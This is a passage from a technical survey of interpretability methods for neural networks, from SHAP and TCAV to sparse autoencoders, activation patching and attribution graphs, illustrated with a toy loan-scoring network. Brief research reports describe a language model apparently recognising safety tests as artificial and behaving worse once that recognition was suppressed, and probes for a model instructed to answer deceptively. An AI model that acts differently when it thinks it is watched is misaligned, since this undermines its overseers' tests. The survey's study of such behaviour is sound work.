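A better defence is that SHAP measures something else, which is how learning a feature's value changes the expected score. In the guarantor example, learning that the applicant has a job raises the expected score, and learning about the guarantor raises it only if the job is still unknown. SHAP averages these effects correctly. But this defence doesn't help a user who reads the guarantor's 0 as "unimportant", and *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) notes that interpreting Shapley values as feature importance remains ambiguous.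 Kumar and colleagues had already advised against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where their meaning is clear. The dispute continues. In a July conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) again presented nuSHAP as the successor to SHAP.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

A feature that drives a prediction may not cause the outcome, even when the attribution is correct. Suppose that losing a job makes people miss payments and default on loans, while the repayment score has no effect on default. Among applicants with a repayment score of 6, 5% default, and among those with a score of 2, 30% do. A network that predicts default from the repayment score can be accurate, and an attribution that assigns the prediction entirely to that score correctly describes the network. But deleting an unemployed applicant's missed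 payments from the file would lower the predicted risk from 30% to 5% while the real risk stayed at 30%.

An attribution can also miss a real cause. If the file also records employment, the network may ignore it because the repayment score already carries the same information. Marginal SHAP then gives employment no credit, although it is the actual cause. Further queries to the network would only show how the network behaves, so a bank that wants to know whether debt counselling would prevent defaults needs an experiment, or data together with defensible causal assumptions.

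Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that explainable AI is "causality in disguise", and that its methods conflict because researchers neglect the causal model behind each question. He means a structural causal model, which contains an equation for how each variable depends on its causes and a probability distribution for influences from outside the model. Such a model can predict which values usually occur together and what happens after an intervention, such as deleting the missed payments. Karimi claims that the true causal model is necessary and sufficient for answering the main questions people ask about data, models and decisions.

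Karimi's proof that the true causal model is sufficient assumes that there are no unmeasured confounders, which are hidden common causes such as a job loss that the bank has no record of. In lending or medicine, this assumption is often in doubt. Karimi also defines a correct answer as one that matches the true causal model, so it follows almost from the definition that having this model is enough. He acknowledges that the model is elusive.

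The claim that a causal model is necessary also looks too strong if it means a model of the world. Checking the bank's file for typing errors, for example, requires no theory of why people default. Karimi separates the causal structure of the world from that of the classifier, and he assigns questions about how a network works to the classifier's structure. His claim is easier to accept if it means a model of the classifier, because the network's own calculation is a causal model, and anyone with the weights has all of it. He describes mechanistic interpretability as a successful case of exact causal discovery on this calculation. But large networks have billions of low-level parts, which he says researchers must group into fewer variables that people can understand.

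## Finding what hidden units and directions stand for

The loan network's second hidden unit, h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), measures how far an applicant's income score exceeds their repayment score, so it could be read as "repayment lags behind income". None of the attributions for the applicant (6, 2) includes this gap, because they divide the network's score between its two inputs, income and repayment.

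An interpretation of h2 describes a quantity inside the network and has to hold for applicants in general, unlike an explanation of why the bank refused one applicant. It applies only to this network, since the other loan network gives identical scores with different hidden units.

In a large network, a unit's value depends on thousands of others, so a reader can't tell from its formula what it stands for. Researchers instead infer this from the unit's values on many inputs. Their methods differ mainly in what a person has to supply.

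### Looking at the inputs that activate a unit

The simplest method is to run the network on many inputs and see which ones produce the unit's highest values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early work of this kind. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus found that early layers of an image network detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Others inspected language networks by hand and found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

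This method needs no labels, but it relies on a person's judgement, which can go wrong. Suppose an engineer inspects h2 on five applicants:

| Applicant | (9, 1) | (8, 1) | (9, 3) | (9, 9) | (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h2 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The top three applicants all have a high income and a poor repayment record, so "high income" and "poor repayment" fit them as well as the correct description does. The applicant (9, 9) rules out "high income", and (1, 1) rules out "poor repayment". Inputs that leave the unit inactive are therefore worth checking, especially those that should activate it if a proposed label is correct.

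### Matching units to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a large collection of labelled images. The labels cover scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, and most of them mark exact pixels. The method tests each unit of a convolutional network as a detector for each concept:

1. Record the unit's value at every place in every image.
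2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of places.
3. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept by the number that are either. This is the Jaccard index again, which work on images usually calls the intersection over union (IoU).
5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

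A minimum of 0.04 is stricter than it looks, because a unit marks only about 0.5% of the area. If a concept covers 10% of the area, even a unit whose marks all fall inside the concept scores only about 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that other minimums changed the number of detectors but not how the networks compared.

"Network Dissection" tested its automatic names for hidden units on a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise places. Raters saw the 15 image patches that activated each unit most and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted descriptions that people had written in earlier work for 194 of 256 units. For those 194 units, they accepted 71% of the automatic names, while a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, the corresponding figures were 37% for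 the automatic names and 82% for the human descriptions.

The method can only assign concepts that somebody has labelled. It labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". A unit that responds to something missing from the labels scores poorly, even if its meaning is clear to a person.

### Why single units often fail

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are the right thing to interpret. They applied a random rotation to the 256 values of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new value was a mixture of all the old ones. This loses no information, since a network that reverses the rotation performs exactly as before. But the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, so single units in this network match concepts far better than random mixtures do.

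A concept doesn't necessarily have its own unit. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, explain that many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. A "feature" here is a property that the network represents internally, not one of its inputs. Under superposition, each feature has its own direction, which is a weighted combination of units.

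Two units can hold three features in this way. Suppose a bank's network has to keep track of three rare facts about applicants, using two hidden values that may be negative. It gives the facts three directions, 120 degrees apart:

bankruptcy: (0.87, 0.5)

guarantor: (−0.87, 0.5)

foreign income: (0, −1)

Adding the directions of all the facts that are true gives the hidden values. To read a fact back, one multiplies each hidden value by the matching number in the fact's direction, adds the results and sets a negative total to 0.

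| True facts | Hidden values | Bankruptcy reading | Guarantor reading | Foreign income reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bankruptcy | (0.87, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| guarantor | (−0.87, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| foreign income | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| bankruptcy and guarantor | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are exact when only one fact is true. When two are true, the readings drop to half strength, and when three are true, the directions cancel out. Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together.

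The second unit has the value 0.5 for an applicant with a bankruptcy and also for one with a guarantor. An engineer who looked at the applicants that activate it would find both kinds and no sensible name for the unit. The directions do have clear meanings, so the remaining methods search for directions.

### Training a probe

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, trained to predict a property from a network's hidden values. A person chooses the property in advance, labels a set of inputs by whether they have it, and runs the network on them to get the hidden values. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of those values.

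Probes can show which information a layer keeps and which it discards. On the loan network, a probe for "income above 5" would succeed, because h1 equals income. A probe for "repayment above 4" would fail on some applicants, because (2, 2) and (2, 6) have the same hidden values, 2 and 0. When repayment is at least as high as income, the hidden layer doesn't record how high repayment is.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained a linear probe on the hidden values of DINOv2, an image transformer that had learned from unlabelled images. The probe classified each part of a photograph as, for example, sand or grass. Its average intersection over union (IoU) was 35.1% on photographs not used to train it. That is below the best specialised systems, but it shows that a weighted sum of DINOv2's hidden values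 carries a good deal of information about categories the network was never taught.

### Concept vectors and the TCAV score

A probe shows that one can read a concept from a layer. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to know how the concept affects the score for a class. Their method is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), and their standard example asks how much stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras:

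1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images. In some of their experiments, 30 images from a search engine were enough to define a concept.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the hidden values of the two sets. Its direction, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v.
3. For each zebra photograph x, calculate the directional derivative S(x) = ∇score · v. The gradient ∇score is taken with respect to the hidden values, so S(x) is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the hidden values move in the direction v.
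4. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

*α-TCAV* (2026) interprets a score near 1 as a mostly positive influence, near 0.5 as neutral and near 0 as mostly negative.

The loan network shows how much depends on the vector. Its score is h1 − h2, so the gradient is (1, −1) for every applicant. Suppose an auditor collects examples of the concept "repayment lags behind income". If the resulting vector is (0, 1), S is −1 for everybody and the TCAV score for approval is 0, so the concept counts against approval. But people whose repayment lags behind their income often have high incomes, and this can tilt the vector towards h1:

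| Concept vector | S(x) | TCAV score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 1 |

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S, not its size, so a moderate change in the vector takes the score from one extreme to the other. The person defines the concept by choosing examples, and anything else those examples have in common can become part of it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because the CEOs in the example photographs wore suits.

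Even a random set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with new random comparison images. They accept a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. On two widely used image networks, the results matched the common-sense expectation that stripes matter for zebras and red for fire engines. The test helps rule out results that depend on a particular choice of comparison images, but it can't detect misleading concept examples, because every run uses the same ones.

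*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) analyses how the comparison images affect TCAV's results. As the number of these images, N, grows, the variance of the vector and of S shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The variance of the TCAV score may not shrink at all if the true value of S is 0 for some inputs, because noise then determines whether those inputs count as positive. According to *α-TCAV*, the best available remedy is still to average over several separate sets of examples, which Kim and colleagues had already proposed.

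### Sparse autoencoders

A person who uses a probe or TCAV finds only what they thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) proposes directions without being given any concepts. It is a small, separate network that learns to rewrite another network's hidden values h as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(W_enc × (h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec × z + b

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ zi

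The list z contains one number for each dictionary feature, measuring how strongly that feature is present. The columns of W_dec are the directions, and b and c are adjustable offsets. The first part of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction ĥ. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the sum of the feature values and so pushes most of them to 0.

The three facts about bank applicants show why the penalty is necessary. Their directions add up to zero, so 1 × bankruptcy and 2 × bankruptcy + 1 × guarantor + 1 × foreign income both produce exactly the hidden values (0.87, 0.5). The penalty is λ for the first description and 4λ for the second, so training favours the one with a single fact.

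The penalty also shrinks the feature values. If only the bankruptcy feature is active, with value z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the feature's value is 0.9 instead of 1. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a fixed rule. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the K largest feature values and sets the rest to 0.

Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE on a late layer of CLIP, an image network that learned from pictures paired with text. The SAE's dictionary had 24,576 features, 32 times the number of hidden values that CLIP has for each patch of an image. Training doesn't name these features, so someone has to name each one by looking at the images in which it is strongest, as with single units. One feature, which the researchers labelled "Brazil", responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving pattern of Copacabana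 Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. When they switched off a feature labelled "blue feathers", the prediction for a photograph of a blue jay changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue.

Stevens and colleagues looked for a Brazil feature in DINOv2 and found one that was active on their Brazilian pictures. But the pictures that activated it most in a large general collection were of lamps, so they rejected the label. Testing a feature only on pictures chosen to fit a label can therefore mislead. The researchers conclude that CLIP learned about countries from text and that DINOv2 did not. The evidence about DINOv2 is weaker, since a concept missing from one dictionary of features could still be present in the network.

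Inspecting thousands of features by hand is slow, so researchers also prompt a language model to describe each feature and then test the description. A person can check a sample of the descriptions, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good description.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared SAE features with concepts that people had marked in photographs, including 312 attributes of birds. They scored each match with F1, which combines the share of a feature's activations that are correct with the share of the attribute's images that it covers. Feature splitting, where an SAE spreads a single concept over several features, can complicate this matching. Suppose one feature is active only for striped bellies on small birds and another only for those on large birds. If each covers half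 the images with striped bellies and makes no mistakes, each has an F1 of 0.67, but together they score 1.

Allowing up to three features per attribute improved the matches, but every type of SAE still scored well below linear probes trained on the same hidden values. The network therefore contained much information about the birds that did not appear as a few separate SAE features.

Klotz and colleagues also made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, for example by changing a bird's plain breast to a spotted one. If a feature stands for spotted breasts, it should switch on when the spots are added. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of birds, features matched the human labels better as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but their response to the edits peaked at a smaller dictionary size and then fell sharply. A feature can match a label in ordinary photographs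 because it tracks something that usually accompanies the attribute, such as the background.

The same experiments are a reason to distrust features whose top images merely look alike. A common measure, which scores a feature by the similarity of the images that activate it, hardly distinguished trained SAEs from one with random weights. By contrast, the response to edits fell to almost zero for the random SAE.

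### Reading language models in their own vocabulary

Probes and SAEs work on language models too, with hidden values recorded at each token. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting SAE features from models with billions of parameters. A language model also has a vocabulary, which provides a set of labels that an image classifier lacks. Its last step multiplies the final hidden values by a matrix W_U to give every token a score. The logit lens applies this step to the hidden values of earlier layers, as if they were the final ones. It works reasonably well in late layers but often gives unreadable results in early ones, because later layers change how the model encodes information.

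In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a correction for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates how a small change in a layer's hidden values affects the final hidden values, at the same token and all later ones. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

token scores = W_U × norm(J × h_layer)

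Here norm is the model's usual rescaling of its final values. Each row of W_U × J is a direction for one token. Averaging over many different prompts gives a more useful label. In a question about legs, the hidden quantity for "spider" may mainly make "8" more likely, but over many prompts it mainly makes the word "spider" more likely.

The J-lens can show steps that a model never writes down. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-lens readings of its middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They repeated this on 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5,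 and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

These readable directions make up only a small part of what the model represents. To measure this, the researchers asked the model to "Tell me about" a concept, recorded its hidden values and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. A combination of 16 J-lens directions accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in what remained. They then told the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced the item's representation with that of another item.

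| What they exchanged | Replacement among the model's top five answers |
| --- | --- |
| J-lens directions themselves | 88% |
| Part of the concept's representation that J-lens directions can express | 59% |
| The remaining part, at equal strength | 5% |

Although small, the readable part therefore has most of the influence on what the model reports about the concept. Other abilities depend on it much less. According to Anthropic, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts when researchers kept it from using these representations.

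The J-lens also misses some information that the model uses. When Claude continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, it broke its lines at about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the readings. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at 20 positions in the same text. An empty reading is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks some information. The method also labels only concepts that fit into a single token, unless it is extended to phrases.

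The J-lens doesn't require users to supply concepts or examples, but they still have to interpret the words it returns. In some safety tests, these words included "fake" and "fictional", which the researchers took as a sign that the model recognised the test as artificial. The same words could also appear if the model had merely noticed a made-up story. Suppressing these representations provided stronger evidence, because in some cases the model then misbehaved in ways it otherwise had not.

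## Checking a claim about a hidden representation

A network can hold information that it never uses. Suppose the bank adds the applicant's age to the loan network's inputs, and a third hidden unit, h3, copies it. If the final step multiplies h3 by 0, the score is still h1 − h2. A probe can then read every applicant's age from the hidden layer without error, even though age has no effect on any decision.

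### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

A probe's accuracy partly reflects what the probe itself has learned. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a control for this that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. They gave every word a random label, trained a second probe to predict these labels, and subtracted its accuracy from the real probe's. If a probe recognises parts of speech with 97% accuracy but learns random labels with 92%, it may mostly be memorising words. A failed probe shows only that a linear classifier can't read the property at that point in the network, according to *Excess Separability* (2026).

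To test whether the network uses a property, one has to change that property in the hidden values. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 by removing a property and measuring how the network's behaviour changed. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, because deleting anything from a layer can impair the network. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* reports that they found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance for the task.

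In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly the model's answer responded to each. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Ablating features on both lists reversed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%. Some gap was likely, since the researchers chose the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the answer. The small effect of the features most aligned with the probe is more surprising.

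The result can also differ between models. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes succeeded on both Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that process images and text, but intervening along the direction had a selective effect only in Chameleon-7B.

### Ablation, replacement and steering

Ablation sets a hidden value to 0 or another fixed value, such as its average. Activation replacement, usually called activation patching, inserts the value the network computed for a different input. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden values. The table shows all three applied to the applicant (6, 2).

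| Intervention | Hidden values (h1, h2) | Score | Decision | Applicant who naturally has these values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | (6, 4) | 2 | refused | (6, 2) |
| ablation: set h2 to 0 | (6, 0) | 6 | approved | (6, 6) |
| ablation: set h1 to 0 | (0, 4) | −4 | refused | nobody |
| replacement: h2 from (6, 5) | (6, 1) | 5 | approved | (6, 5) |
| replacement: h2 from (9, 2) | (6, 7) | −1 | refused | nobody |
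| steering: add 1 × (0, 1) | (6, 5) | 1 | refused | (6, 1) |
| steering: add 4 × (0, 1) | (6, 8) | −2 | refused | nobody |

If h2 measures how far income exceeds repayment, setting it to 0 should make the network score the applicant as if their repayment score matched their income. The network's score does rise from 2 to 6, which turns the refusal into an approval. Replacement can test the same claim at other values. For example, inserting the value of h2 for (6, 5) should give a score of 5, and it does.

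### Hidden states that no input produces

Repayment scores are never negative, so h2 can't exceed h1 for any real applicant. Setting h2 to 0 stays within this limit. The resulting hidden state, (6, 0), never occurs for the applicant (6, 2), but it does for (6, 6), so the test shows how the network treats a state that occurs naturally. Setting h1 to 0 breaks the limit and produces a score of −4, lower than any application could get. Grey patches in photographs cause the same problem, but in the input rather than the hidden layer.

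Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping single hidden values between inputs must eventually produce an unnatural state, unless each value can vary over its full range regardless of the others. They also find unnatural states in practice with three common methods, including SAE reconstruction. Steering is especially risky at high strengths, and they note that some published experiments multiplied features by as much as 15.

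An unnatural state can be harmless. Changing h3 to an impossible age would affect nothing, because the rest of the network doesn't use that unit. But an unnatural state can also activate parts of the network that are inactive for real inputs. Suppose the loan network has an extra unit in a later layer, e = ReLU(h2 − h1), and its score is h1 − h2 + 5e. Since h2 never exceeds h1 for real applicants, e is 0 and their scores stay the same. Suppose a researcher believes that the direction (0, 1) represents good credit, and adds 4 × (0, 1) to the refused applicant's hidden values. The extra unit takes the value 2, the score becomes −2 + 10 = 8, and the network approves the loan. This seems to confirm the researcher's belief, although for real applicants a higher h2 at the same income always lowers the score. Adding 1 × (0, 1) would have revealed the mistake, because it lowers the score from 2 to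 1.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off revealed which interventions had relied on them. On a task that required choosing between "he" and "she", two common measures of how far hidden values are from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying those interventions. Rerunning the model with every later unit held within its natural range, and measuring how much of the effect survived, worked better. In the loan example, this check holds e at 0 and the approval disappears. The check was much less reliable when each unit in the planted pathway stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual.

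Methods that search for a direction until the intervention succeeds are particularly vulnerable. On the same task, when the planted pathways involved units outside their natural range, 81–100% of one such method's successes depended mainly on those pathways. But the pathways were artificial, and in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammar task, but only after Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

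### Circuits and attribution graphs

A circuit is a set of network parts that together perform a task. An attribution graph traces these parts for a single input and gives each connection a number for how much it contributes.

For the applicant (6, 2), income contributes 6 to h1 and 6 to h2, while repayment contributes −2 to h2. The score adds h1 and subtracts h2, so income's total effect is 6 − 6 = 0 and repayment's is 2. The graph shows that income has no net effect because its two paths cancel, which a list of credits for the inputs can't show. This cancellation holds only while income exceeds repayment. For (2, 6), h2 is inactive and only the path from income through h1 remains.

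Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew attribution graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from more interpretable features, and traced how these features influenced one another on a given prompt. When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. To test this chain, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, and the model answered Sacramento.

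They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are not representative of the model's behaviour. Each graph also combines many claims. If a chain has five links and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole chain has only a 59% chance of being right. The numbers on the connections are attributions, so they also depend on a reference, which in the loan graph is an applicant with 0 for both income and repayment.

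### Testing against random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signals predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because the analysis ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. Many interpretability methods find plausible explanations even in untrained networks with random weights.

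Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then tested whether it could use the description to recognise where the feature was active. For the larger Pythia models, the scores were similar whether the weights were trained or random.

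A random network still produces a different pattern of hidden values for each word, so an SAE can find a real feature that responds to a single word, and such a feature is easy to describe. Features became less tied to particular words in later layers, but only in the trained models. Heap and colleagues cite earlier studies that found clearer differences between trained and random networks, in one-layer language models and in models of chess games.

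Good reconstruction is weak evidence too. The three facts about bank applicants had the directions (0.87, 0.5), (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1). A dictionary containing (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can reproduce each of them perfectly with at most two features, but only foreign income, (0, −1), gets a feature of its own. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a larger scale, with artificial hidden values generated from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others and about 20 active at a time. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all the features were equally common.

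They also trained SAEs on the hidden values of real language models while keeping parts of each SAE random. The partly random versions scored nearly as well on the usual tests:

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of reading a concept from few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
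| Success at editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

However, "partly random" covers several versions. In the most successful one, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so it could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. When the directions could not change at all, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

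*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a statistical remedy that resembles the randomisation test for saliency maps. Researchers apply their method to B networks with the same architecture but random weights, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. At the usual threshold of 0.05, up to one in twenty random networks would pass by chance.

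The paper tried this on three probes. At every trained layer of BERT, an early language model, a probe for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish it from probes on random copies. A probe for parts of speech beat those on random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is available from the words themselves.

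Pythia-160m's word embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the location of places. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. Comparing trained layers with random ones therefore measures what training has added to a representation. Researchers still need an intervention to find out whether the network uses that representation.

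### More than one good description

Even a correct intervention may not single out one explanation. Suppose a bank's network records a bankruptcy in two units, A and B, and refuses the application if either is on. Switching off only one of them doesn't change the decision. In an equivalent example, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that a circuit with only A, one with only B and one with both all reproduce the network's behaviour. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. Researchers can distinguish the circuits by switching on each unit separately for an applicant without a bankruptcy. The network refuses the application each time, and only the circuit with both units predicts both refusals. In a large network, researchers rarely know in advance which interventions will distinguish the possible circuits.

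Features can be ambiguous in the same way. There are two sensible ways to divide up the hidden values of (6, 2):

(6, 4) = 6 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1)

(6, 4) = 2 × (1, 0) + 4 × (1, 1)

The top line describes the applicant by their income, 6, and by the gap between income and repayment, 4. The bottom line uses the smaller of the two scores, 2, and the same gap. Both descriptions work for every applicant, but removing the gap has a different effect in each. Removing 4 × (0, 1) keeps income at 6 and in effect raises repayment to 6. This leaves (6, 0), and the network approves the loan. Removing 4 × (1, 1) keeps the smaller score at 2 and in effect lowers income to 2. This leaves (2, 0), and the network still refuses. Both states occur naturally. Saying that someone "ablated the gap" is therefore incomplete without saying which score was held fixed, just as a SHAP chart is incomplete without its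 reference.

Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found similar ambiguity in language models. Adding some features from a large SAE to a smaller one improved the smaller one, so it had been incomplete. But the features of large SAEs could often be broken down further. When the researchers trained another SAE on the feature directions, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

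They suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and don't conclude that SAEs are useless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise holds that no single explanation of a network is correct for all purposes. But once researchers have fixed the question, the permitted kinds of explanation and the measure of error, which explanations do best is an objective matter.

SAEs can be judged by whether they are more useful than simpler tools. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 data sets, including conditions with scarce or mislabelled data. The SAE features sometimes performed better on individual data sets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. A Google DeepMind team reported in 2025 that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent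 in users' requests better than SAE-based probes when the requests differed from the training data. The team gave SAE research lower priority as a result.

These comparisons concern properties that somebody has already labelled, where an ordinary probe has the advantage. SAE features can help with other tasks, such as breaking a probe down into its component features. Tiwari and colleagues selected features of the truthfulness probe by their activity as well as their alignment with the probe. Ablating these features reversed 17.6% of the model's answers, compared with 6.1% for the features most closely aligned with the probe. In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire described a practical use of SAE features at the online retailer Rakuten, where a system uses probes on them to detect personal information.

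Better training may remove some of the faults. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often an active feature stays active when the text is rephrased. For rare features in TopK SAEs, the average fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as the number of features allowed per token rose from 32 to 128, even though reconstruction improved. Many rare features ranked barely high enough to be selected, so a small change in wording could push them out. They added a training objective that keeps a feature ranked above its closest competitors when the wording changes. This raised the average for rare features by 8.83 percentage points on new texts, with little effect on reconstruction.

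## Choosing between explaining a decision and interpreting the network

Switching off h2 makes the loan network approve the applicant (6, 2). The same test changes nothing for this applicant in the other loan network, which gives the same score as the first whenever income and repayment are both 0 or more:

h1 = ReLU(x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

score = h1 − h2

Call this one the repayment network, because its h1 copies the repayment score, and the original the income network.

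| | Income network | Repayment network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden values (h1, h2) for (6, 2) | 6, 4 | 2, 0 |
| Score for (6, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Score for (6, 2) with h2 switched off | 6 | 2 |
| Score for (−1, 2) | 0 | −1 |

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search can't distinguish the networks as long as they submit only inputs of 0 or more.

The bottom row is different. Suppose a self-employed applicant made a loss, which the bank records as an income score of −1, and nobody has tested such an input. The income network gives a score of 0 however large the loss is, because h1 = ReLU(x1) turns every negative income into 0. The repayment network's score falls as the loss grows. Someone who has read the formulas can predict this before the application arrives, but the scores of ordinary applicants aren't enough to predict it, because both networks fit them perfectly.

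An outsider could also find the difference by submitting (−1, 2), but would have to think of trying a negative income. A large network also has far more possible inputs than anyone could test. In this case the difference wouldn't change the decision, since both scores are far below 3. It would matter if the bank used the score for something else, such as barring people with negative scores from reapplying.

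Knowing how a network works internally can therefore help predict its behaviour outside the tested range, but it doesn't help explain why the bank refused (6, 2). A decision-level method can also accidentally use inputs outside that range. For example, with (−1, 2) as the reference, SHAP gives income a credit of 2 for the income network and 3 for the repayment network.

### Implementation invariance

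Sundararajan and colleagues require attributions to be identical for any two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs, a property they call implementation invariance. An attribution assigns credit for an output to the input features, a task defined without reference to hidden units. Training can also produce different weights for the same function, depending on the random starting weights, and it would be undesirable for the explanation to change for that reason alone.

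Gradients satisfy the axiom, and so do LIME and Integrated Gradients. DeepLIFT, the method on which DeepSHAP builds, does not. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two functions:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

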